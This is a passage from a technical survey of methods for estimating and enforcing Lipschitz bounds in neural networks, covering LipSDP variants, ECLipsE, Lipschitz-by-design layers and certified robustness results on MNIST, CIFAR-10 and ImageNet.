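General solvers that take many quick steps use less memory per step, but their results are harder to trust. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, Mosek returned 7.43 after 11 minutes, and the solver SCS returned 7.38 after almost four hours. Both were minimising the same quantity, so the lower number may come from a point that slightly violates the matrix condition. Wang and colleagues do not know whether 7.38 is a valid bound. When they stopped SCS after 50 steps, it sometimes returned zero or infinity.

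### One small matrix for each pair of layers

Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, break up the LipSDP matrix using its pattern of zeros. In a graph with a node for each row and an edge wherever the matrix may have a nonzero entry, the edges join nodes in the same layer or in neighbouring layers. This graph is chordal, meaning that every cycle of four or more nodes has an edge between two nodes that aren't next to each other in the cycle. Its maximal cliques, the groups of fully connected nodes that can't be enlarged, are the pairs of neighbouring layers.

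A classical theorem covers matrices with such a pattern. If a matrix has no negative eigenvalues, it is a sum of smaller matrices, one per clique, that have none either. The converse also holds. The proof that ReLU(ReLU(3x)) has constant 3 already has this form. Apart from the slope restrictions, it consists of

(3Δx - a)² + (a - b)²,

where a and b are the changes after the inner and the outer ReLU. One square contains only the input and the first layer, and the other contains only the two layers.

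The resulting program, Chordal-LipSDP, has exactly the same optimum as LipSDP, so its bound is equally tight. The largest network that Xue and colleagues tested had 49 hidden layers of 50 neurons and two inputs. For that network, Chordal-LipSDP replaces one matrix with 2,452 rows with 49 matrices of at most 100 rows each. The small matrices overlap and must add up to the original, so the solver still has to find them all together, with many more unknowns. On 50 random networks, Chordal-LipSDP was much faster than LipSDP beyond about 20 layers, but not always at 10 layers or fewer.

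Xue and colleagues also let users add multipliers for pairs of nearby neurons, which lowered the computed values by at least a factor of ten. The two-neuron tanh network had already shown that these multipliers are invalid. In a footnote added after publication, Xue and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, only the version without them certifies the Lipschitz constant, so the lower values are not guaranteed to be upper bounds.

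### LipDiff

LipDiff, an algorithm by Wang and colleagues, does not use an interior-point solver. It replaces the matrix condition with a penalty, added to the objective, for violating it. Ordinary gradient descent on a graphics processor can then minimise the sum.

They start from an equivalent form of LipSDP in which the Lipschitz bound is ζ/2. Here ζ is one of the unknowns in a matrix C that must have no positive eigenvalue. LipDiff minimises

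ζ + p · (largest eigenvalue of C, or 0 if that is negative).

If the penalty weight p is too small, the minimum can lie below any valid bound. A large enough p can be found by adding redundant constraints, based on the fact that no neuron's output can change by more than the length of its input weight vector times the change in the input. These constraints don't change the optimum, but they add unknowns to the diagonal of C. Suppose C violates its condition by having a largest eigenvalue α > 0. Raising these unknowns and ζ subtracts α from every diagonal entry, which repairs the violation, and ζ has to rise by exactly pα. For one hidden layer and one output, p is 2 plus the sum of the squared lengths of the neurons' input weight vectors. Half the objective's value is therefore a valid bound at every point, even where C violates the condition.

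For the test network, p = 2 + 9 + 1 = 12. With all unknowns at zero, C contains only the output weights (1, -1), and its largest eigenvalue is √2. This gives a bound of 12√2/2 ≈ 8.49, which is valid but loose. LipDiff instead chooses its starting unknowns with a formula that gives the product bound, here 4.47, and then lowers the bound towards LipSDP's value of 3.

The table gives results from 2024 for one output of each network. The last two columns refer to LipDiff.

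| Network | Rows in matrix | Product bound | LipSDP with Mosek | LipDiff | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1,041 | 9.31 | 4.82 | 4.90 | 29 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,021 | 24.79 | out of memory | 14.76 | 179 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 22,529 | 35.45 | out of memory | 14.82 | 46 min |

LipDiff's bounds depend heavily on its starting values. When these were random, it lowered the bounds only to 2,202 and 1,732 on the two convolutional networks. LipDiff also stops before reaching the optimum. A slower version that computes every eigenvalue exactly reduced the bound for the MNIST convolutional network to 13.08 in nine minutes, so LipDiff's 14.76 is at least 13% above LipSDP's value.

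The faster version estimates the largest eigenvalue with the Lanczos method. Like power iteration, this method needs only products of the matrix with vectors and approaches the true value from below. For the networks in the table, Wang and colleagues recomputed the eigenvalue exactly before reporting a bound. They could not do this for the whole of AlexNet, their ImageNet example, at once, so they split it. LipDiff lowered the bound on the three fully connected layers from 67.8 to 22.4, and the bound on the last three convolutional layers from 2,887 to 2,355. Together, the two reductions make the bound for AlexNet 73% lower than the product bound.

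The matrix for the convolutional part has 140,609 rows, and its eigenvalue was estimated with the Lanczos method. Any error makes the eigenvalue too small, and the penalty weight multiplies that error. The 2,355 is therefore an estimate. Of the improvements for AlexNet, only the 67% on the fully connected layers uses an exact eigenvalue.

Xu and Sivaranjani later got poor results when they ran LipDiff on random networks. On a network with 50 layers of 40 neurons, its bound was 2.6 million times the product bound. Gradient steps on a function with kinks can raise its value, and the published pseudocode returns the last value. This may explain how a run can end so far above its start. Returning the lowest value found would avoid this.

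### ECLipsE

Xu and Sivaranjani break the problem up by layers, as Xue and colleagues do, but their algorithm finishes with one layer before it moves to the next. Only one matrix, M, passes from layer to layer. If Wᵢ is the weight matrix of layer i and Λᵢ is the diagonal matrix of its multipliers, the recursion is

M₀ = I

Gᵢ = Wᵢ · Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ · Wᵢᵀ

Mᵢ = Λᵢ - ¼ · Λᵢ · Gᵢ · Λᵢ

After the last hidden layer, the method computes one more G with the output weights. The Lipschitz bound is the square root of this G's largest eigenvalue.

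Kuang and colleagues explain what M does. It defines a weighted length, in which a change Δx has the squared length ΔxᵀMΔx. The slope restrictions of one layer, weighted by its multipliers, give

ΔyᵀΛΔy ≤ ΔyᵀΛWΔx.

Completing the square shows that the right-hand side is at most ΔxᵀMΔx + ¼ΔyᵀΛGΛΔy, with the old M. Moving the last term to the left gives

Δyᵀ M_new Δy ≤ Δxᵀ M_old Δx.

The weighted length of the change therefore never grows from one layer to the next. M₀ is the identity, so the first weighted length is the ordinary length of the input change. For the single neuron ReLU(3x), G is 9, and the best multiplier is 2/9. M₁ is then 2/9 - 1/9 = 1/9, so Δy²/9 ≤ Δx² and the bound is 3.

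This form of the program is equivalent to LipSDP, because multipliers satisfy the LipSDP condition exactly when every M in the recursion is positive definite and the last one satisfies the condition for the output layer. ECLipsE can give a looser bound only because it fixes the multipliers one layer at a time. At layer i, it solves a small SDP to find the Λᵢ that minimizes the largest eigenvalue of Gᵢ₊₁. This is the best choice for the next layer, but a different one might be better for later layers.

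This conflict does not arise with one hidden layer, and ECLipsE gives the same bound as LipSDP-Neuron. For the test network, the multipliers 2/9 and 2/3 give a bound of 3. In experiments on random networks with up to 100 layers, ECLipsE's bound was at most about 1% higher than LipSDP-Neuron's wherever LipSDP-Neuron finished within 15 minutes.

For a network with n layers of m neurons, ECLipsE's computation time grows like nm⁴ instead of n⁴m⁴, so it is linear in depth. On a laptop in 2024, LipSDP-Neuron took 789 seconds on a network with 20 layers of 100 neurons, and ECLipsE took 36 seconds. ECLipsE took 189 seconds for 100 layers of the same width. It was still slow on wide networks, and exceeded the 30-minute limit with 50 layers of 300 neurons.

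### ECLipsE-Fast

The fast version needs no SDP. It gives all neurons in a layer the same multiplier, which comes from a formula:

λᵢ = 2 / (largest eigenvalue of Gᵢ).

This choice makes the smallest eigenvalue of Mᵢ as large as possible, and ignores the weights of the next layer. On the test network, the calculation is short enough to do by hand:

1. G₁ is the matrix with rows (9, 3) and (3, 1). Its largest eigenvalue is 10, so λ₁ = 0.2.
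2. M₁ = 0.2 · I - 0.01 · G₁, which has rows (0.11, -0.03) and (-0.03, 0.19).
3. The inverse of M₁ has rows (9.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 5.5).
4. With the output weights (1, -1), the last G is 9.5 + 5.5 - 2 · 1.5 = 12.

The bound is √12 ≈ 3.46, compared with 3.24 for LipSDP-Layer, which finds the best shared multiplier, and 4.47 for the product bound. Fast's bound never exceeds the product bound. If σ is the largest eigenvalue of Gᵢ, every eigenvalue of Mᵢ is at least 1/σ, and replacing Mᵢ by I/σ at every layer would give exactly the product of the norms.

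The amount of computation grows like nm³. In the 2024 experiments, Fast took 0.19 seconds for 100 layers of 100 neurons, and 15.6 seconds for 50 layers of 1,000 neurons. On that second network, the widest, its bound was only 9% below the product bound, compared with 38% below at the same depth with 20 neurons per layer. On these random networks, the benefit of the tighter methods shrinks as the layers get wider.

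The same experiments probably contain an error in the results for CPLip, the method of Combettes and Pesquet, that makes it look the most accurate on small networks. In all 18 cases with a CPLip result, the value is almost exactly half of LipSDP-Layer's. On networks with one hidden layer, it is less than half the product bound, although CPLip's formula cannot give a value that low. A missing factor of 2 would explain both discrepancies.

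### A family of closed formulas

Fast's formula for the multiplier is only one of many that work. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the recursion gives a valid bound for any positive multipliers that keep every M positive definite. That is the case if

Λᵢ⁻¹ - ¼ · Gᵢ

has only positive eigenvalues. Any quick way to find a diagonal matrix larger than ¼Gᵢ in this sense therefore gives a new Lipschitz bound without an SDP. They propose four, each with an adjustable number c:

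- **SN** uses the multiplier 2c/σ for the whole layer, where σ is the largest eigenvalue of Gᵢ and c lies between 0 and 2. Fast is the case c = 1.
- **GC** gives neuron j the multiplier 2c/rⱼ, where rⱼ is the sum of the absolute values in row j of Gᵢ. It relies on Gershgorin's circle theorem, which locates the eigenvalues of a matrix from its row sums.
- **GCS** rescales the rows and columns of Gᵢ before adding up the rows.
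- **Shift** takes half the diagonal of Gᵢ as it is and bounds only the rest by its spectral norm.

The choice matters for the test network, whose best multipliers are in the ratio 1 to 3. The row sums of G₁ are 12 and 4, so GC gives this ratio without a search.

| Formula | c | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| SN (Fast) | 1 | 3.46 |
| SN | 1.38 | 3.24 |
| GC | 1 | 3.16 |
| GC | 4/3 | 3 |
| GCS | 1 | 4.55 |
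| Shift | 2 | 3.06 |

GC with c = 4/3 matches the LipSDP optimum, while GCS with c = 1 gives a looser bound than the product bound. Every result is a valid bound, so a user can compute all four for several values of c and keep the lowest.

Syed and Hu recommend this because no formula gave the best bounds on every network. On four MNIST networks from the ECLipsE experiments, Shift gave the best bounds, 3% to 8% below Fast, and GC was worse than Fast on three of them. On deep random networks with 100 neurons per layer, GC was best. They generated the random networks with Xu and Sivaranjani's published code, and their values for Fast agree with the 2024 ones, so the results can be compared directly.

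| Layers | Product bound | Fast | GC | ECLipsE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.346 | 0.310 | 0.30 | 0.276 |
| 50 | 46.5 | 39.5 | 37.4 | 33.3 |
| 100 | 95.3 | 74.6 | 67.6 | 57.7 |

At 100 layers, GC closes about 40% of the gap between Fast and ECLipsE. It also runs faster than Fast, because adding up rows takes less work than finding an eigenvalue. The best c depends on the network. Setting c to 1.3 tightened the SN bound on the MNIST networks but loosened it on the random ones.

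### Convolution and pooling

All of these methods can handle a convolutional layer by writing it out as one huge matrix, as LipDiff did for AlexNet. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) avoids this by describing the layer the way engineers describe machines. A state stores the information needed from earlier inputs, and a fixed rule updates the state and produces the output. For the filter (1, 1, 1), the state holds the previous two inputs, and each output is the sum of the new input and the two stored ones.

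For images, there are two states, one for each direction, and the calculation starts at the upper left corner. A layer with 3×3 filters and 64 input and output channels needs 128 numbers in each state. Together with the 64 channels, that gives a matrix with 320 rows for any image size, while the full matrix for a 32×32 image has 65,536 rows. If the filter moves in steps of more than one pixel, the method first regroups neighbouring pixels into extra channels.

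Pauli and colleagues then treat the network as a system that changes over time, with one layer per time step, and work backwards from the output. At each layer they look for a matrix X such that the weighted length of the change does not increase across the layer. The weighted length must be at least the ordinary length at the output and at most γ times the ordinary length at the input, where γ is the Lipschitz bound. For fully connected layers, X is ECLipsE's M times a constant.

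Because each condition concerns one layer, a user can chain layers of different types. The paper derives conditions for convolutions, average and maximum pooling, residual layers and state-space layers, which process sequences. For some of these layers, X must have a restricted form to keep the condition solvable, which can loosen the bound. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the method gave much lower bounds than the product of the norms and handled larger networks than LipSDP.

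### Sorting and Householder activations

LipSDP also requires each neuron's output to depend only on its own input. MaxMin, a popular activation in 1-Lipschitz networks, doesn't meet this requirement because it sorts its inputs in pairs. GroupSort, which sorts larger groups, doesn't meet it either.

One could write MaxMin with ReLU functions:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ - x₂)

min(x₁, x₂) = x₂ - ReLU(x₂ - x₁)

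LipSDP then gives a bound of √2 ≈ 1.41, although sorting never increases distances and the true constant is 1. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show that new constraints are necessary. The cause is again an activation pattern that no input produces. The two ReLU neurons have opposite inputs, so they are never on together, but LipSDP allows both to be on. In that case both outputs equal x₁, and a change of 1 in x₁ changes the output by a vector of length √2.

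Their constraints for sorting use two facts. The change in a sorted group is never longer than the change in its inputs, and sorting leaves the sum of the group unchanged. The length constraint gets a multiplier λ ≥ 0. The sum constraint is an equation, so its multiplier γ can have either sign. For a pair of neurons, the multipliers form the matrix

```
[ λ + γ     γ   ]
[   γ     λ + γ ]
```

and with one hidden layer, the conditions for a bound of √ρ are that T - W₂ᵀW₂ and ρI - W₁ᵀTW₁ have no negative eigenvalues.

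Replacing ReLU with MaxMin in the test network gives max(3x, x) - min(3x, x) = 2|x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 2. With λ = 2 and γ = -1, T has rows (1, -1) and (-1, 1), so it equals W₂ᵀW₂. Then W₁ᵀTW₁ = (3 - 1)² = 4, and the bound is 2. The negative γ removes the part of the change that both neurons share, which MaxMin preserves and the output layer cancels. Without the sum constraint, γ would be 0 and the bound would be 4.47.

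The same scheme covers Householder activations, which leave a vector unchanged if it lies on one side of a plane and reflect it across the plane if it lies on the other. The part of the vector that lies in the plane never changes, and the scheme uses this in place of the sum. With groups of two, the extended program has as many multipliers as LipSDP-Neuron.

### How much of the gain is rescaling

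Rescaling the neurons' weights tightens the product bound without solving any of these programs. In the MNIST test by Kuang and colleagues, it gave 54% of ECLipsE's improvement. Their search has one unknown per hidden neuron and needs only a standard optimiser and automatic differentiation. The share is smaller on the test network, where the best scaling lowers the bound from 4.47 to 4, about a third of the way to 3.

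The rescaled product bound doesn't use the fact that ReLU slopes are never negative. It holds for any slopes between -1 and 1, so it also applies to tanh networks. Multiplying a tanh neuron's input weights by 2 and halving its output weights changes the function, but the bound depends only on the Jacobian. In the Jacobian, the slopes form a diagonal matrix, so the scaling factors on either side of it cancel.

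Rescaling was also about nine times faster than ECLipsE in that test, but Kuang and colleagues solved ECLipsE's small SDPs with SCS at a very strict tolerance, which may have slowed it. In 2024, Xu and Sivaranjani's own program took under 8 seconds for random networks with five layers of 100 neurons. Rescaling gave a bound of 21.9 on Kuang and colleagues' MNIST network. On another MNIST network of the same size, trained the same way, Fast gave 18.79 and Shift gave 17.32. Both are closed formulas that use the slope restriction, and Fast took hundredths of a second on random networks of similar size, so they are a stronger alternative to the SDP than rescaling alone.

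## Training networks to a chosen bound, from 2020

A tighter bound helps little if the network's Lipschitz constant is itself large. From 2020, researchers therefore tried to choose the bound first and train the network to satisfy it. Spectral normalisation already did this, at least approximately, for the product bound. Researchers now wanted to do the same for LipSDP's tighter bound, which restricts the network less.

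LipSDP is a semidefinite program only when the weights are fixed. During training the weights are also unknown, so the matrix entry TW₁ becomes a product of unknowns, which an SDP solver cannot handle.

### Alternating gradient steps with an SDP

Pauli and colleagues proposed a way round this in the same 2020 paper that refuted LipSDP-Network. They fix the multipliers T in advance, usually by running LipSDP on a network that has already been trained. They also add a row and a column for the network's output, which turns the square W₂ᵀW₂ into a linear entry. For one hidden layer and a bound L, the condition is that this matrix has no positive eigenvalue:

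```
[ -L²I    W₁ᵀT     0   ]
[  TW₁    -2T     W₂ᵀ  ]
[   0      W₂     -I   ]
```

The matrix is linear in L² and in both weight matrices, so a solver can now search over the weights.

Fixing the multiplier T rules out some networks that meet the bound. For example, the single neuron w₂·ReLU(w₁x) has Lipschitz constant |w₁w₂|, so w₁ = 2 and w₂ = ½ satisfy a bound of 1. With the multiplier fixed at 1, the matrix condition becomes w₁² + w₂² ≤ 2, which excludes these weights. A multiplier of ¼ would allow them but exclude others. The set of weights with |w₁w₂| ≤ 1 is not convex, and each choice of multiplier allows only a convex subset of it.

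The training keeps two copies of the weights and repeats three steps:

1. Run gradient descent on the first copy, with a penalty for straying from the second copy.
2. Solve an SDP to find weights that satisfy the matrix condition and stay close to the first copy. These become the second copy.
3. Add the remaining difference between the copies to a running total, which pulls them together more strongly in the next round.

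In one version, the user sets the Lipschitz bound L, and the second copy of the weights satisfies it after every round. In the other, the SDP also minimises L², weighed against closeness to the first copy. Pauli and colleagues used the version that minimises L² in their experiments, so they tested a penalty on the bound, not a fixed limit.

They trained a network with 50 tanh neurons on MNIST images shrunk to 14×14 pixels.

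| Training | Test accuracy | Lipschitz bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 96.65% | 96.6 | 56 s |
| weight decay | 90.58% | 9.49 | 57 s |
| with the SDP | 96.45% | 8.74 | 2,566 s |

The SDP lowered the bound by a factor of 11 with almost no loss of accuracy, while weight decay lost six percentage points to reach a similar bound. But training with the SDP took 45 times as long. LipSDP can measure this network's bound using only 50 multipliers, but training the network means solving for 10,300 weights, and the solver's running time grows with roughly the cube of the number of unknowns. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* gives around 1,000 neurons as the practical limit of such methods.

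ul Abdeen and colleagues removed the need to fix T. They rewrite the network so that its activation functions have slopes between -1 and 1, and the matrix condition then becomes convex in the multipliers and the rewritten weights together. The link between the rewritten weights and the original ones is still not convex, so the method may stop short of the best network. On MNIST it reached a bound of 9.8 with 97.1% accuracy, against 13.2 and 96.3% for their rerun of Pauli's method.

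Their faster version, for larger networks, treats each layer separately. It gives the product of the spectral norms, which for the test network is 4.47 rather than 3, although they present it as an equivalent way to split up LipSDP. It also checks each norm only along a few random directions, which they draw before training. A ResNet-18 trained this way on ImageNet had 63% accuracy and a bound of 65,464. With a margin of 10, that bound certifies a radius of about 0.0001.

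### Layers that satisfy the condition for any weights

A layer can also have a form that satisfies the matrix condition whatever its weights are. Training then needs no solver, only ordinary gradient descent. Several groups had found such layers by different routes when Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, derived them all from one condition. Let W be any weight matrix and T a diagonal matrix with positive entries such that T - WᵀW has no negative eigenvalue. Then both of these layers are 1-Lipschitz:

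g(x) = W T^(-1/2) x + b

h(x) = x - 2 W T⁻¹ σ(Wᵀx + b)

In the second, σ is any activation function with slopes between 0 and 1, such as ReLU.

The first claim follows directly, because the squared length of the change in g is Δxᵀ T^(-1/2) WᵀW T^(-1/2) Δx, and replacing WᵀW by T can only increase this, to ‖Δx‖². For the second, let Δv = WᵀΔx be the change in the neurons' inputs and Δy the change in their outputs. The change in h is Δx - 2WT⁻¹Δy, and its squared length is

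‖Δx‖² - 4 · ΔvᵀT⁻¹Δy + 4 · ΔyᵀT⁻¹(WᵀW)T⁻¹Δy.

Replacing WᵀW by T again can only increase the result, and the last term becomes 4 · ΔyᵀT⁻¹Δy. So the squared length is at most

‖Δx‖² - 4 · ( Δy₁(Δv₁ - Δy₁)/t₁ + … + Δyₙ(Δvₙ - Δyₙ)/tₙ ).

Each term in brackets is a slope restriction divided by a positive number, so none is negative and the change in h is never longer than Δx.

The smallest example has one input, one neuron, W = 1 and T = 1. Then h(x) = x - 2·ReLU(x) = -|x|, whose slope is 1 or -1 everywhere except at 0. The usual rule for residual blocks, 1 plus the product of the layers' constants, would give 3. The theorem gives a smaller bound because it accounts for the neuron's output being subtracted from the input that produced it.

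Each choice of T gives a different layer:

| Layer | Form | Entries of T |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | g | the squared spectral norm of W, for every neuron |
| Almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) | g | tᵢ = the sum of the absolute values in row i of WᵀW |
| Convex potential layer (CPL) | h | the squared spectral norm of W, for every neuron |
| SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) | h | as in AOL, but with entry j of row i multiplied by qⱼ/qᵢ |

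*A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) introduced **convex potential layers**. Each layer takes one gradient descent step on a convex function of x whose gradient is Wσ(Wᵀx + b). The longest step guaranteed not to move two points further apart is 2 divided by the squared spectral norm of W. The method estimates this norm with one round of power iteration during training and 100 rounds at test time. Power iteration underestimates the norm, so the step can be slightly too long. In the example above, an estimate of 0.9 instead of 1 for the squared norm would make the slope -1.22 for positive x.

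**Almost-orthogonal layers** (AOL) avoid estimating a norm. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, divide each column of W by the square root of the sum of absolute values in the corresponding row of WᵀW. If T is the diagonal matrix of these sums, Gershgorin's theorem shows that T - WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues, so the rescaled matrix has spectral norm at most 1. For a diagonal W with entries 2 and 1, spectral normalisation gives singular values of 1 and 0.5, while AOL divides each column by its own length and makes both 1. If the columns are not perpendicular, the row sums are larger and AOL shrinks the matrix more. Training tends to make the columns nearly perpendicular, which gives the method its name.

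Araujo and colleagues introduced **SDP-based Lipschitz layers**. The trainable positive numbers q let the network shift slack from one neuron to another. For the test network's input weights (3, 1), equal q's give T = diag(12, 4), while q = (3, 1) gives T = diag(10, 10), the CPL choice. In October 2023, Araujo and colleagues added an erratum saying that an implementation error had made the accuracy figures in their original paper inaccurate. The theorem is unaffected, but the original figures should not be used.

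### The Sandwich layer

In all of these layers T covers one layer at a time. LipSDP gains much of its accuracy by treating neighbouring layers together. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* keeps that advantage with a layer that places the activation function between two weight matrices:

x ↦ √2 · AᵀΨ σ( √2 · Ψ⁻¹Bx + b ), where AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I

and Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, which rescales the neurons.

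A and B must satisfy an equation, so gradient descent cannot change them freely. The Cayley transform solves this by computing them from matrices that have no constraints. With one neuron and one input, it takes any number y and returns

A = (1 - y²)/(1 + y²), B = -2y/(1 + y²),

whose squares always add up to 1. Larger layers need a matrix inverse at every training step, and convolutional layers need one for each frequency.

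A stack of sandwich layers, with the chosen bound multiplied in at the input and output, can represent exactly the networks that satisfy the LipSDP condition for that bound. For example, the copy of the test network with the shifted bias, divided by 3, has Lipschitz constant 1, and its slope rises by 1 at x = 0 and falls by 1/3 at x = 1. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and a product bound of 1 cannot compute this function, because its slope can change by at most 1 in total. Sandwich layers can, because LipSDP certifies a bound of exactly 3 for the undivided copy. The spectral norms of the resulting network's weight matrices may multiply to more than 1.

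*LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025), which proposes a further construction, ranks six methods by their accuracy on unaltered inputs. The Sandwich layer was significantly better than each of the other five.

### Certified accuracy and its price

A 1-Lipschitz network can be certified at radius r only for inputs where its margin is at least √2 · r, so training has to aim for large margins. Brau and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to subtract an offset, typically √2 times the target radius, from the score of the correct class during training. The loss is then low only if the original score of the correct class exceeds the others by more than the offset. Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images, falls as the target radius increases.

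The standard radii for CIFAR-10 are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42), where each colour value of a pixel runs from 0 to 1. These radii are small, since a change of length 36/255 could alter one colour value by 36 of its 255 levels, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a level each.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) gives the most recent comparison. The columns after clean accuracy show certified accuracy, in per cent, at each radius.

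| Network | Parameters | Clean | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 236 million | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, extra generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

The trade-off is clearest between CPL, which has 7 points more clean accuracy, and AOL, which has 16 points more certified accuracy at the largest radius. The table has no row for the Sandwich layer, which Hu and colleagues list only for two harder datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, a Sandwich network with 39 million parameters certified 24.7% of images at radius 0.14, compared with 23.2% for an SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters. On CIFAR-100, a Sandwich network certified 35.3%, compared with 36.7% for a much larger SLL network.

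LipNeXt uses orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, instead of an SDP or any of the four layers. It replaces convolutions by shifting some channels one pixel sideways or up and down, and its activation function takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged. None of these steps shrinks a small change in its input, so the product bound of 1 for this part of the network is very close to its true Lipschitz constant.

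Keeping a matrix orthogonal during training is usually slow. Hu and colleagues multiply it at each step by the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix, one whose transpose is its negative. The exponential is a rotation, and a rotation times an orthogonal matrix is still orthogonal. Because the steps are small, the method uses only the first few terms of the exponential series. With the smallest steps, this approximation stretches lengths by at most about two parts in ten million. These errors build up, so the method resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

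Larger networks alone did not improve certified accuracy. Going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%, because the network overfitted the 50,000 training images. Adding images from a diffusion model fixed this. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size requires twice as much data.

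On ImageNet, the loss of clean accuracy is still large. Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-parameter network for each of two radii:

| Target radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best earlier 1-Lipschitz result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 14.2% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 76% clean accuracy with a small fraction of the parameters. At radius 1, the larger network certifies fewer than one image in four. The earlier result at radius 0.14 used generated training images, and LipNeXt did not.

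These certificates also depend on the computer's arithmetic. Hu and colleagues train in a 16-bit number format to save time, and Brau and colleagues note that the constant of 1 then relies on the precision of the whole calculation. Brau and colleagues also report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in GloRo, a widely used certifier. In one demonstration, GloRo certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but an attack found adversarial examples within that distance.

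Certificates of this kind are now used beyond classification. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies them to networks that label every pixel of an image. It uses the plain product bound, which is informative when every layer is Lipschitz by design.

### Penalising the product bound

Kuang and colleagues argued in 2026 that the product bound can work without any of the special layers. They train an ordinary stack of layers with a penalty on the product bound, so that gradient descent makes the bound tight. Many sets of weights compute nearly the same function, and the penalty pushes training towards the set with the smallest bound.

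The proof is for a simplified case, a network that has no activation functions and whose weight matrices multiply to the identity. The true Lipschitz constant is then 1, and the product bound K can be anything from 1 upwards. For example, diagonal matrices with entries (2, 1) and (½, 1) multiply to the identity, but their spectral norms are 2 and 1, so K is 2. By the theorem, K reaches its minimum of 1 exactly when each matrix has all its singular values equal.

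K is at least 1, because the norm of the identity is 1 and a product of norms is never less than the norm of the product. The matrices other than the last one, W, multiply to W⁻¹, so K is also at least ‖W‖ · ‖W⁻¹‖, the ratio of W's largest singular value to its smallest. If K is 1, that ratio is 1 too, and the same reasoning applies to the remaining matrices in turn.

The theorem identifies the best weights but does not prove that gradient descent finds them, and it does not extend to ReLU networks. A ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot compute |x| with a product bound below 2, so a penalty can lower the bound further only by changing the function the network computes.

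### An activation function made of cosine and sine

Kuang and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with a function that turns each number v into the pair (cos v, sin v). The squares of the derivatives, -sin v and cos v, add up to 1, so a small change in v produces a change of the same length in the pair. ReLU erases every change in a neuron that is off, but the product bound counts that neuron as if it were on.

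The next layer multiplies the cosines by a weight matrix A and the sines by a weight matrix B, then adds the results. It contributes the spectral norm of A and B side by side to the product bound. This is exact for one neuron, because the steepest slope of A cos x + B sin x is √(A² + B²), which is also the norm of the row (A, B).

These layers have no internal biases, which removes the cancellations that the product bound misses when neurons differ only in their biases. The trigonometric addition formulas turn any shifted sine into a combination of cos x and sin x. For example, sin(x) + sin(x + π) is always zero, so both coefficients are 0 and the bound is 0.

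Each neuron also gets a trainable scale λ, and its pair becomes (λ cos(v/λ), λ sin(v/λ)). The scale cancels in the derivatives, so it doesn't affect the bound. A large λ makes the sine nearly a straight line, and a small one makes it oscillate quickly.

To reach a chosen bound L*, training minimises the loss plus μ times the product bound K. Every 200 steps, the penalty weight μ changes by the rule

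μ ← μ · K / L*.

The penalty weight μ doubles if the bound K is twice the target L*. It halves if K is half of L*, which lets the network use more of the slope the target allows. The weight stops changing only when K equals L*. Kuang and colleagues call μ a multiplier, but it is unrelated to the multipliers in T.

### Results on MNIST

The first test compared six methods on MNIST classification at ten target bounds between 10 and 100. All the networks had hidden layers of 100 neurons. The table gives the training loss at four of the bounds. The last two columns are for the methods that penalise the product bound.

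| Target bound | Sandwich | AOL | CPL | SLL | ReLU | Cosine and sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻² | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 16.7 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻³ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 27.8 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

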